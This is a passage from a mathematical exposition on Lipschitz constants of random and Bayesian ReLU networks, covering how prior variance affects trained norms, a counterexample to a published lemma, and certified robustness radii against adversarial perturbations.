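Removing the activations from a ReLU network can raise or lower its Lipschitz constant, so results for linear networks do not automatically apply to ReLU networks. The absolute value network from earlier, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, becomes $x-x=0$ without its ReLUs. Conversely, a network with two hidden layers can be constant because its neurons are dead, even though its linear version is not constant.

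With one hidden layer, however, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with a single output is always at least half as sensitive as its linear version. Suppose the linear version is steepest in direction $v$, with slope $s$. Far out along $v$, the neurons whose input rises along $v$ are active and those whose input falls are inactive. Far out in the opposite direction, the reverse is true. The ReLU network's slopes along $v$ in these two regions add up to $s$, so one of them must be at least $s/2$. Biases only change how far out these regions begin.

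Geuchen and colleagues apply this to the variant of He initialization described earlier, with $d$ inputs, $N$ neurons in each hidden layer and one output, whose weights have variance 1. With one hidden layer, the linear version has a slope of about $\sqrt{2d}$, so the ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is at least about $\sqrt{d/2}$. They also prove an upper bound of $C\sqrt d$ that holds with high probability, where $C$ does not depend on the width, the input dimension or the biases. The Lipschitz constant is therefore of order $\sqrt d$.

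The product bound for the same network is about $\sqrt{2N}$ when the width $N$ is much larger than $d$, whereas the true constant does not grow with $N$.

The proof of the upper bound shows why the product bound is so loose. With the hidden layer fixed, the network's slope at an input $x$ in a direction $z$ is the inner product of the output weights with a vector $Y$ of changes in the hidden neurons. The product bound allows $Y$ to point in any direction, including along the output weights, which have length about $\sqrt N$. But the inputs have only $d$ dimensions, so they can produce only a limited set of vectors $Y$. Dudley's inequality bounds the largest inner product of a Gaussian vector with any member of a set, using the number of small balls needed to cover the set. Here it gives a bound of order $\sqrt d$ on the slope.

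### Deeper ReLU networks

For networks with $L$ hidden layers, Geuchen and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\sqrt d/4$, provided that the biases are symmetrically distributed and the width is at least a constant times $dL^2$. Their upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant is

$$C\,(2\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{L\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{eN}{d+1}\Big)}\,\sqrt d .$$

The gap between the two grows exponentially with depth. It comes from the product bound, because the proof still bounds the length of $Y$ by multiplying the norms of the hidden layers, each about $2\sqrt2$. These results left open whether random networks really become exponentially more sensitive with depth.

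They do not, at least when they are wide and have no biases. Dirksen and colleagues, in the October 2026 revision of their paper, prove that such networks satisfy

$$c\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}\;\le\;\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\le\;C\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-c\,d\ln(eL)}$, provided that $N\ge C\,dL^6\ln(eL)$. The constants $c$ and $C$ have no stated values but are the same for all networks. Increasing the number of hidden layers from 1 to 100 multiplies $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ by only 2.4.

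At any single input, each hidden neuron is equally likely to be active or inactive, because its weights are symmetric around zero. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) show that replacing the pattern of active neurons with independent coin flips doesn't change the distribution of the gradient. The average squared length of the gradient is then $d$, whatever the depth, so the typical slope at any chosen input is about $\sqrt d$. It remains to find how much steeper the slope is at the steepest input.

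For the upper bound, Dirksen and colleagues use the fact that the gradient depends on the input only through the pattern of active neurons. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a random hyperplane. Few of these hyperplanes separate two nearby inputs, so the inputs have almost the same pattern, and the same reasoning applies to the later layers. It is therefore enough to bound the gradient on a finite grid of inputs. Without biases, changing an input's length does not change which neurons are active, so the grid only has to cover inputs of length 1. Its spacing has to shrink as a power of $L$, which requires about $e^K$ points, with $K$ of order $d\ln(eL)$. The largest of $e^K$ independent standard Gaussian numbers is about $\sqrt{2K}$, which explains the order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$.

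The lower bound uses a similar number of points, spaced about $1/L$ apart. At each point $x$, the proof considers the slope between two inputs on either side of it,

$$\frac{f(x+h\nu)-f(x-h\nu)}{2h},$$

where $\nu$ is a fixed direction and $h$ is of order $1/L$. With the hidden layers fixed, these slopes are Gaussian. Dirksen and colleagues show that the slopes at different points differ substantially from one another. Sudakov's inequality then implies that the largest of them is at least of order $\sqrt K$.

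An earlier version of the paper proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt d$ and left the logarithmic factor open. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested using slopes between pairs of inputs and drafted a proof, which the authors checked and rewrote.

### Other distances and nonzero biases

The same theorem covers every $\ell^p$ distance. For $p\ge2$ the Lipschitz constant is of order $d^{1-1/p}\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which is $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ for $\ell_\infty$ distances. For $p$ between 1 and 2 it is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$, the same as for Euclidean distance.

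The choice of input matters much more for $\ell_1$ budgets than for Euclidean or $\ell_\infty$ budgets. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change across all pixels, so an attacker making a small change does best by changing only the pixel with the largest slope. At a given input, that slope is only of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$, but some inputs have a pixel with a slope of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$. For Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the steepest input is steeper than a typical one by a factor of order only $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$.

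Adding biases cannot lower the Lipschitz constant. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a larger and larger $r$, the biases matter less, and $f(rx)/r$ approaches the output of the same network without biases. The lower bound therefore holds for biases with any distribution.

The upper bound weakens to order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln N})$ if the biases come from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and thin tails, such as a Gaussian. In the proof, the region where the biases can affect which neurons are active extends to a distance from the origin that grows like $3^L$, and the grid has to cover all of it. The number of grid points is then also exponential in $L$, which produces the $\sqrt L$. Nobody has shown whether networks with biases reach this upper bound.

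### A network with 100 inputs and a million neurons per layer

The table applies these results to networks without biases, with $d=100$ and $N=10^6$.

| Hidden layers | Product bound | Root-mean-square slope at one input | $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,430 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4,040 | 10 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 11,400 | 10 | 14.5 |

With three hidden layers, the first weight matrix has a norm of about 1.43, the next two each have a norm of 2.83, and the output weights have a norm of 1,000. The product of these norms is about 11,400.

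The last column gives the Lipschitz constant only up to an unknown factor, so dividing 11,400 by 14.5 does not show exactly how loose the product bound is. The slope at one input has no unknown factor, and it implies that a typical draw's Lipschitz constant cannot be much below 10. The product bound is therefore at most about 1,100 times too large. The width condition for three hidden layers is $N\ge153{,}000\,C$, which a million neurons meet if $C$ is at most about 6.5.

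### Why the average of all draws is constant

Before seeing any data, a Bayesian neural network predicts with an average over networks drawn from its prior. Under the standard zero-mean prior, reversing the signs of all the weights and biases in the last layer gives an equally likely network with negated logits. The two networks cancel in the average, so the expected logits are exactly zero for every input.

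A similar argument works for the class probabilities. Swapping the last-layer weights and biases of two classes gives an equally likely network with the probabilities of those classes exchanged. Each of the $C$ classes therefore has expected probability $1/C$ at every input.

Neither argument depends on the prior variance, the depth or the activation function. The argument for probabilities also holds for the Cauchy prior, under which the expected norms are infinite. The expected output of an untrained network is therefore constant at every prior variance, so its Lipschitz constant is zero.

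The network used by Blaas and Roberts illustrates the difference between the bound, the draws and the average. Its hidden layers, with 32, 64 and 32 neurons, are far too narrow for the theorem on wide networks, but the coin-flip calculation works at any width and allows for Gaussian biases. Each hidden layer halves the average squared slope, because half its neurons are inactive on average. The root-mean-square slope of one logit at a given input is therefore

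$$\alpha^4\sqrt{\frac{784\times32\times64\times32}{2^3}}\approx2{,}530\,\alpha^4.$$

| Prior variance $\alpha^2$ | Spectral product | Slope of one logit in a draw | Slope of the expected logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 550 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 55,000 | 2,530 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.5 million | 253,000 | 0 |

For a single draw, the spectral product is at most about 22 times too large by this measure, much closer than in the wide networks above. It also scales correctly with the prior variance, since both the bound and the slope of a draw are proportional to $\alpha^4$. For the average, however, no constant factor can correct the bound, because the quantity it bounds is zero.

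The prior's mean function is constant, so lowering the variance $\alpha^2$ makes individual draws flatter but cannot make their mean smoother. Blaas and Roberts conclude from their propositions that a smaller $\alpha^2$ gives the mean function a smaller Lipschitz constant. This is true only of the bound their formula gives, since they call any valid upper bound a Lipschitz constant.

This also weakens the next step of their argument, where they suggest that properties of the prior carry over to the posterior, so a smoother prior should lead to a smoother trained network. The prior's mean function is the same for every $\alpha^2$, so it gives no reason to expect this. Any benefit of a small prior variance has to come from its effect on the individual draws and on the posterior.

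An average over finitely many draws is not exactly constant, so the measured sensitivity of the prior is not zero. Averaging the logits of 100 independent draws gives a root-mean-square slope one tenth that of a single draw.

### Why single draws are easy to attack

Although the average is constant, an attacker can easily change the classification of a single draw. A linear function $f(x)=w^\top x$ with a random direction $w$ illustrates the basic reason. When the input dimension $d$ is high, $w$ is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so $|f(x)|$ is typically only about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Moving the input along $w$ changes the output at the rate $\|w\|$, so a step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is enough to change its sign. For an image with 784 pixels, this is about 3.6% of the image's length.

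Bartlett and colleagues prove that random ReLU networks of fixed depth behave in the same way. For any fixed nonzero input, a step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its length relative to the input is at most

$$c_3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $c_3$ depends on the depth. Their networks have no biases and a single output, which can stand for the difference between the logits of two classes. The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes within a ball around the input that is large enough to contain the step, so the network is nearly linear there. The narrowest layer must not be too narrow compared with the widest, but the widths can otherwise vary a great deal.

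When these networks have no biases, the prior variance makes no difference to the attack. Changing $\alpha$ multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same at every input. A draw scaled to have a tiny Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly as easy to fool as the same draw scaled to have a huge one. With biases, lowering the variance can make the attack harder, but it does so by making the draw give nearly every input the same label. The last layer's biases shrink in proportion to $\alpha$, while the contribution of the input shrinks like $\alpha^D$, so the biases determine the class at small variances.

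Making a random network wider does not make it robust to adversarial examples. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues covers only widths less than exponential in the input dimension, which left open whether wider networks might be robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this restriction and allowed many other activations. They prove only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work. Their result extends to Gaussian processes, the limit of random networks as the width becomes infinite.

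Another explanation is that when a classifier on a high-dimensional sphere assigns a substantial share of inputs to each class, most points lie close to the boundary between the classes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses related geometric arguments for networks whose first layer is a random convolution. There can be any number of later layers, of any width, as long as the activations are odd functions, such as tanh.

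Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network can be so close to constant that it has no adversarial examples if its depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension. This may seem to conflict with the theorem of Dirksen and colleagues, in which the Lipschitz constant rises slightly with depth.

The two results are compatible because a deep network can be steep only over very short distances. The steep steps in the lower bound are about $1/L$ long, so a slope of $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ changes the output by about $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}/L$. For inputs of length 1, the output is typically of size 1, so once $L$ is far above $\sqrt d$, these steps are too small to change the output's sign. A random network can therefore have a large Lipschitz constant without having adversarial examples.

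An average of a limited number of random networks is not as robust as the full average over the prior. Averaging the logits of 100 untrained networks without biases reduces both the slope and the typical difference between two logits to a tenth, so an attacker needs a perturbation of about the same size as before. Only the full average is immune to attack, and it gives every class the same probability.

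## How the prior variance changes the norms after training

Under the prior, the average network is constant for every variance $\alpha^2$, so a small $\alpha^2$ can improve robustness only through its effect on the trained network. Blaas and Roberts claim that lowering $\alpha^2$ shrinks the means and variances of the weights in a mean-field posterior, and that this lowers the bound on the expected output. Their proof has a gap, and part of the claim is false. A weaker version is true for both the mean-field and the exact posterior, but it doesn't establish how fast the norms fall or whether the network still fits its data when they do.

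### The objective that training maximizes

Variational inference searches for the mean-field posterior $q$ that is closest to the exact posterior. It does this by maximizing the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_q[\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

The first term is high when draws from $q$ fit the data well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb E_q[\log q(\theta)-\log p_0(\theta)]$, measures how far $q$ is from the prior and is zero only when the two are equal. Blaas and Roberts print the first term without its logarithm, but the same proof works for both versions.

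If weight $i$ has mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$, the divergence from the Gaussian prior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{m_i^2+s_i^2}{\alpha^2}-1-\log\frac{s_i^2}{\alpha^2}\right].$$

The choice of $\alpha^2$ affects the optimum only through the first fraction. Up to a constant, the objective is therefore

$$A(q)-\frac{R(q)}{2\alpha^2},\qquad R(q)=\|m\|_2^2+\sum_i s_i^2,$$

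where $A(q)$ contains the expected log-likelihood and the terms $\tfrac12\log s_i^2$, which keep the variances above zero. $R$ is the expected squared length of the vector of all weights and biases, $\mathbb E_q\|\theta\|_2^2$.

This penalty resembles weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss. The penalty here applies to the means and variances together, and a smaller prior variance makes it stronger.

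### Where the proof of Lemma 1 fails

In Lemma 1, Blaas and Roberts state that $\|m\|_2$ and every variance are monotonic functions of $\alpha^2$. Their proof starts at the optimum for one prior variance, where all derivatives of the objective are zero, and then lowers $\alpha^2$. At the old optimum, the derivative with respect to every variance is now negative, and the derivative with respect to every nonzero mean points towards zero. They conclude that all the variances and means are smaller at the new optimum.

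Each derivative shows only how to improve the objective by changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. At the new optimum all the parameters have changed, and because the weights interact through the likelihood, lowering one can mean that raising another improves the objective. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) gives the correct formula for a small change. The formula multiplies the vector of derivatives by the inverse of the objective's matrix of second derivatives, which can reverse the sign of individual entries.

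A five-weight network, worked out here as a counterexample, shows such a reversal. The network has four inputs, one hidden neuron, one output, and no activations or biases. It computes $b\,a^\top x$, where $a$ holds the four first-layer weights and $b$ is the output weight. Suppose there are 100 observations with noise of variance 1, the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and the least-squares coefficients form a vector $r$ of length 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, list the optimality conditions for networks of this kind. For the means $m_a$ and $m_b$ they are

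$$m_a=100\,s_a^2\,m_b\,r,\qquad m_b=100\,s_b^2\,r^\top m_a .$$

Substituting the first condition into the second gives $s_a^2s_b^2=1/10{,}000$ whenever the means are not zero, so if one variance falls, the other must rise. Solving the remaining conditions gives the following optima.

| Quantity | $\alpha^2=1$ | $\alpha^2=0.1$ | $\alpha^2=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each first-layer weight | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.0099 |
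| Squared length of the first-layer means | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Variance of the output weight | 0.0030 | 0.0086 | 0.0096 |
| Squared mean of the output weight | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total expected squared norm $R$ | 3.59 | 1.82 | 0.049 |
| Lipschitz constant of the expected output | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0 |

When $\alpha^2$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance of the output weight nearly triples and its squared mean more than doubles. The increase in variance contradicts Lemma 1. The lemma's other claim, about the length of the whole vector of means, holds in this example, but the proof does not establish it in general.

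In Corollary 1, Blaas and Roberts state that the bound on the expected output is also monotonic in $\alpha^2$, because the squared Frobenius norm of each layer's means is part of the sum $\|m\|_2^2$. But one layer's norm can rise while the sum falls, as the output layer's does.

### What can be proved for the mean-field posterior

The total $R$ does behave as hoped. The proof, derived here, compares two global optima. Let $q_1$ be optimal for the smaller prior variance $\alpha_1^2$ and $q_2$ for the larger one $\alpha_2^2$. Each is at least as good as the other under its own prior:

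$$A(q_1)-\frac{R(q_1)}{2\alpha_1^2}\ge A(q_2)-\frac{R(q_2)}{2\alpha_1^2},\qquad A(q_2)-\frac{R(q_2)}{2\alpha_2^2}\ge A(q_1)-\frac{R(q_1)}{2\alpha_2^2}.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $A$ and leaves

$$\big(R(q_2)-R(q_1)\big)\left(\frac1{2\alpha_1^2}-\frac1{2\alpha_2^2}\right)\ge0.$$

The second bracket is positive, so $R(q_2)\ge R(q_1)$. The total expected squared norm cannot fall as the prior variance rises, whatever the architecture or the data.

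Training may reach only a local optimum. If that optimum is strict and moves smoothly as $\alpha^2$ changes, the formula of Giordano and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It gives the derivative of $R$ with respect to $1/\alpha^2$ as $-\tfrac12g^\top H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $R$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negated objective. This derivative is never positive, because $H$ has only positive eigenvalues at such an optimum. Neither argument covers two training runs that end in unrelated local optima.

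A bound on the total also bounds the product. Applying the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to the layers' expected squared norms, after Jensen's inequality, gives

$$\prod_{l=1}^D\mathbb E\|W_l\|_F\;\le\;\prod_{l=1}^D\sqrt{\mathbb E\|W_l\|_F^2}\;\le\;\left(\frac RD\right)^{D/2}.$$

The right-hand side bounds the Lipschitz constant of the expected logits when the activations have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, and it cannot rise when $\alpha^2$ falls. In the example it is $R/2$, which drops from 1.79 to 0.91. However, it is looser than the product of the separate layers when the layers differ in size. For Blaas and Roberts's four-layer network under the prior with $\alpha^2=1$, it is about 55 million, while the product is 5.8 million.

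For ReLU networks without biases, a sharper comparison avoids this loss. One can rescale the layers by factors that multiply to 1 without changing the network's output or the product of the layer norms. Among all such versions of $q$ with a given product, the objective is highest when

$$\mathbb E\|W_l\|_F^2=\alpha^2(n_l+\nu)$$

for every layer, where $n_l$ is the number of weights in the layer and $\nu$ is the same for all layers. A larger product requires a larger $\nu$, which raises every layer's norm and therefore the total $R$. Networks with larger products thus always lose more when the penalty gets stronger. Comparing two global optima as before shows that the product of root-mean-square norms cannot rise when $\alpha^2$ falls. So Corollary 1 is true for these networks in the form that Jensen's inequality gives, even though a single layer can grow. Blaas and Roberts's networks have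 biases, for which only the looser bound $(R/D)^{D/2}$ is proved here.

### The exact posterior

The exact posterior can be treated in a similar way, without any optimization. Write $\lambda=1/\alpha^2$. The posterior density is proportional to the likelihood times $e^{-\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2/2}$, and only the exponential depends on $\lambda$. Giordano and colleagues prove a version of a long-known rule: when a parameter changes, a posterior average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the derivative of the log-density. For the squared norm this gives

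$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E\|\theta\|_2^2=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\|\theta\|_2^2,\,-\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\big)=-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\|\theta\|_2^2\big).$$

A variance is never negative, so lowering the prior variance cannot raise the expected squared norm.

The rule also gives a bound on the network, by a step that Blaas and Roberts do not take. If $h$ is any increasing function, the covariance of $h(\|\theta\|_2^2)$ with $\|\theta\|_2^2$ cannot be negative, because the two rise and fall together. The posterior average of $h(\|\theta\|_2^2)$ therefore cannot rise as $\alpha^2$ falls, provided that it is finite. Choosing $h(z)=(z/D)^{D/2}$ and applying the inequality of means inside each draw gives

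$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathbb E f)\;\le\;\mathbb E\prod_{l=1}^D\|W_l\|_F\;\le\;\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{D}\right)^{D/2}\right],$$

again for the logits and for activations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The last expression is monotonic in $\alpha^2$ even when the layers are not independent, since the product is never split into separate averages. For classification the average is always finite, because the likelihood is at most 1 and Gaussian weights have finite moments of every order.

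### Smaller norms, nearly the same function

The norms can fall without making the trained network much less sensitive. In the five-weight example, cutting $\alpha^2$ from 1 to 0.1 halves $R$ but lowers the Lipschitz constant of the expected output by only 9%. Most of the reduction in $R$ comes from shrinking the first-layer weights and enlarging the output weight, which hardly changes the function.

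This kind of rescaling has less effect on the ratio of a mean to its standard deviation. In the example, the length of the first-layer means divided by the standard deviation of each weight changes only from 9.8 to 9.3. The experiments in *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) show a similar pattern in larger networks. Training with three different priors gave clearly different standard deviations in each layer, but the ratios of mean to standard deviation followed similar paths.

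Blaas and Roberts acknowledge that they have no result on how fast their bound falls as the prior variance shrinks. They note that if the bound is small only for tiny variances, the theory merely confirms that a constant predictor is smooth.

One can obtain a rate by comparing the optimum with the prior itself, whose KL divergence is zero. In classification the log-likelihood is never positive, so the optimal $q$ satisfies

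$$\frac{\|m\|_2^2}{2\alpha^2}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)\;\le\;-\mathbb E_{p_0}[\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta)].$$

As $\alpha^2$ approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches $n\ln C$ for $n$ training examples and $C$ classes, because a network with vanishing weights gives every class probability $1/C$. The squared means therefore shrink at least in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The variances do too, because the same inequality limits how far each $s_i^2/\alpha^2$ can exceed 1. In the limit, all weights and biases vanish and the network makes the same prediction for every input.

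This rate is too weak to be useful at realistic variances. Blaas and Roberts train on 5,000 images in 10 classes, so $n\ln C$ is about 11,500. At $\alpha^2=0.01$, the inequality allows $\|m\|_2^2$ to be about 230. If four layers shared that equally, the product of their norms would be about 3,300.

The collapse can happen well before this limit. In the five-weight example, the means are exactly zero at every $\alpha^2$ below about 0.0103, even with 100 informative observations. The expected output under the exact posterior is never flat here, because the exact posterior keeps the dependence between $a$ and $b$ that a mean-field posterior leaves out.

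A prior variance that looks modest has a more severe effect in a deeper network. In a ReLU network with $D$ layers and no biases, the prior scale only multiplies the logits by $\alpha^D$, as *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) also shows. Training with prior variance $\alpha^2$ is therefore equivalent to training with prior variance 1 and multiplying the logits by $\alpha^D$ before softmax. With four layers and $\alpha^2=0.01$, the factor is 0.0001, so the weights have to move very far from the prior before the network can separate the classes.

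Learning the prior variance from the data does not always prevent collapse. In *Global Analytic Solution for Variational Bayesian Matrix Factorization*, Nakajima, Sugiyama and Tomioka solve a case in which the data are one observation of the product of two weights, with noise of variance 1. They optimize the same objective over the product of the two weights' prior standard deviations. When the observed value is 1.5, the optimum is zero. When it is 2.1, there is a local optimum at 1.37, but zero is still better. When it is 2.7, the best choice is 2.26.

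### Wide networks that ignore the data

Increasing a mean-field network's width can also make it constant, even with the prior variance fixed. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) study networks with $N$ neurons per hidden layer, weights with prior variance 1, and each layer's input divided by the square root of its dimension. They prove that for odd Lipschitz activations, such as tanh, the optimal mean-field predictions converge to those of the prior as $N$ grows. The whole distribution of the output converges for Gaussian noise, and its mean and variance converge for several other likelihoods, including the logistic.

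With one hidden layer and no output bias, the expected output is

$$\mathbb E f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt N}\,\mathbb E[W_2]\;\mathbb E\big[\phi(W_1x/\sqrt d+b_1)\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. If the first-layer means were zero, the last factor would be zero too, because the noise is symmetric and $\phi$ is odd. Both factors therefore need nonzero means. The KL divergence is at least half the sum of the squared means, so each group of means has length at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which gives

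$$\|\mathbb E f(x)\|_2\le\frac{2}{\sqrt N}\left(1+\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt d}\right)\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

Comparing the optimum with the prior, as above, then bounds the divergence by a constant that does not depend on $N$, so the expected output tends to zero as the network widens. These bounds are too loose to apply at the usual widths, but experiments showed the effect at smaller widths than the bounds require. In networks trained on two points with values $-1$ and $1$, the mean was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width exceeded 1,000.

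As the weights return to their prior, the expected output becomes flat, but the expected norms do not reflect this. For one hidden layer, the spectral product is then about $(\sqrt N+\sqrt d)/\sqrt d$, which is 101 for $N=10^6$ and $d=100$ and grows without limit as $N$ increases.

For networks with one hidden layer and no activation, Zhang and Randrianarisoa derive an exact threshold for when every mean is zero. With the data from the five-weight example and their scaling of the prior, this happens when the width exceeds 2,500. The expected output of the exact posterior instead approaches 96% of the least-squares prediction as the width grows.

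A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a number $T$ below 1, which gives the data more weight. In this example, the means stay at zero unless $T$ is below $50/\sqrt N$, or 0.05 at a width of one million. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no schedule of the form $T=\tau/N^c$ recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior's predictions. The variance starts to change only when $T$ is of order $1/N$, and by then the mean has moved past its correct value to the least-squares prediction. For any fixed $T$, the comparison of two optima still applies, so $R$ remains monotonic in $\alpha^2$.

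Coker and colleagues show that their theorem does not extend to ReLU, which is not an odd function. Under the prior, the average output of a ReLU hidden neuron varies with the input. Giving each output weight a mean of $1/\sqrt N$ therefore makes the network's mean prediction vary too, and adds only ½ to the KL divergence, however wide the network is. On a dataset they constructed so that such a prediction fits well, the optimal mean prediction stays away from the prior's. On the other datasets they tried, ReLU networks did not always approach the prior, but their fit still tended to worsen as they widened. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the posterior does revert to the prior for ReLU and for the cross-entropy loss used in classification, but for networks with one hidden layer whose output is divided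 by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$.

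## What a Lipschitz bound proves about robustness, and what it leaves open

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's outputs can change when the input changes by a given amount. The margin determines how much the outputs must change before the predicted class changes, so any guarantee of robustness requires both the bound and the margin.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Suppose the logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ in Euclidean distance, and the network predicts class $c$ with margin $M$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by some vector $\Delta$ of length at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead of class $c$ over a rival $b$ changes by $\Delta_c-\Delta_b$. For a given length of $\Delta$, this is largest when $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_b$ are equal and opposite and all other entries are zero, so it is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$. The predicted class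 therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives this margin certificate. It also gives an often sharper version, which multiplies a bound on the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer by $\|w_c-w_b\|_2$, the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states the certificate for any $\ell_p$ norm, replacing $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1-1/p}$, which is 2 for $\ell_\infty$.

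The certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. A network that misclassifies an image with high confidence can have a large certified radius there. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

### The certificate for an averaged prediction

A Bayesian network averages class probabilities, so the margin to use is the gap $g$ between the two highest averaged probabilities. For a ReLU network, let $B$ be the expected product of the layers' spectral norms, or the product of their expected norms if the layers are independent. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so the vector of averaged probabilities has a constant of at most $B/2$. Substituting this into the certificate gives a radius of at least

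$$\frac{g}{\sqrt2\cdot B/2}=\frac{\sqrt2\,g}{B}.$$

If the top two classes have averaged probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the gap is 0.9. With $B=20$, the certified radius is then 0.064.

This is far too small to cover a typical attack on MNIST. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on 784 pixels allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.8. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, covering that length would require $B$ to be about 0.5 or less. About 5% of MNIST images are also less than 4.06 from an image of another class. The regions within 2.8 of two such images overlap, so no classifier can label every point of both regions correctly.

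This difficulty comes from converting $\ell_\infty$ distance to Euclidean distance, since the $\ell_\infty$ budget itself is achievable. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network with a median certified Euclidean radius of 1.02, which guarantees robustness only to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.036. They report that a method designed for $\ell_\infty$, which needs more computation, had certified a budget of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same architecture.

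The guarantee covers the averaged prediction, not the prediction of any single sampled network. Someone who samples 100 networks once and keeps them can compute the gap and the average product of norms from those 100, which makes the certificate exact for that predictor. If the software samples new networks for every image, the gap fluctuates, with a standard error of up to 0.1 for 100 draws, and the certificate has to allow for this.

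### Dividing every logit by ten

Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten in a single network makes both the network's Lipschitz constant and its margin ten times smaller. As in the untrained networks discussed earlier, this doesn't change the network's decisions, so every adversarial example still works. The certified radius also stays the same, because it depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant.

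Blaas and Roberts infer robustness from a small Lipschitz constant alone, though they suggest in their discussion that the margin might explain their mixed results.

For an average of softmax probabilities, the same rescaling can change decisions. Suppose a two-class network has three equally likely draws, one favouring the first class by a logit difference of 8 and the other two favouring the second class by 2. The average probability of the first class is 0.41, so the second class wins, as it would in a majority vote. If every draw's logits shrink to a tenth, that average becomes 0.53 and the first class wins. This happens because softmax is nearly linear for small logits, so the average follows the mean logit difference. Further shrinking reduces both $B$ and the gap between the average class probabilities almost in proportion, so the certified radius approaches a limit instead of growing.

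A large margin alone doesn't show that a network is robust either. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at that image, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 removed it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified the same image to a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

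Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks to improve the ratio directly. During training, they added $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the logit of every wrong class, where $c$ is the desired radius and $L$ the current bound. The correct class's logit then had to exceed every other logit by at least that much for the image to count as correctly classified in the training loss. They compared this method with three that only restrain the weights, testing all four on photographs of house numbers. The table shows accuracy under a Euclidean attack.

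| Training method | No attack | Length 0.2 | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |

Penalizing spectral norms made almost no difference compared with ordinary weight decay, while margin training more than doubled accuracy under perturbations of length 0.5. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the networks use batch normalization and only margin training included its learned scaling factors in the bound. Those factors rescale each layer's output, so they can undo a penalty on the weights.

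### Robust networks with large norms

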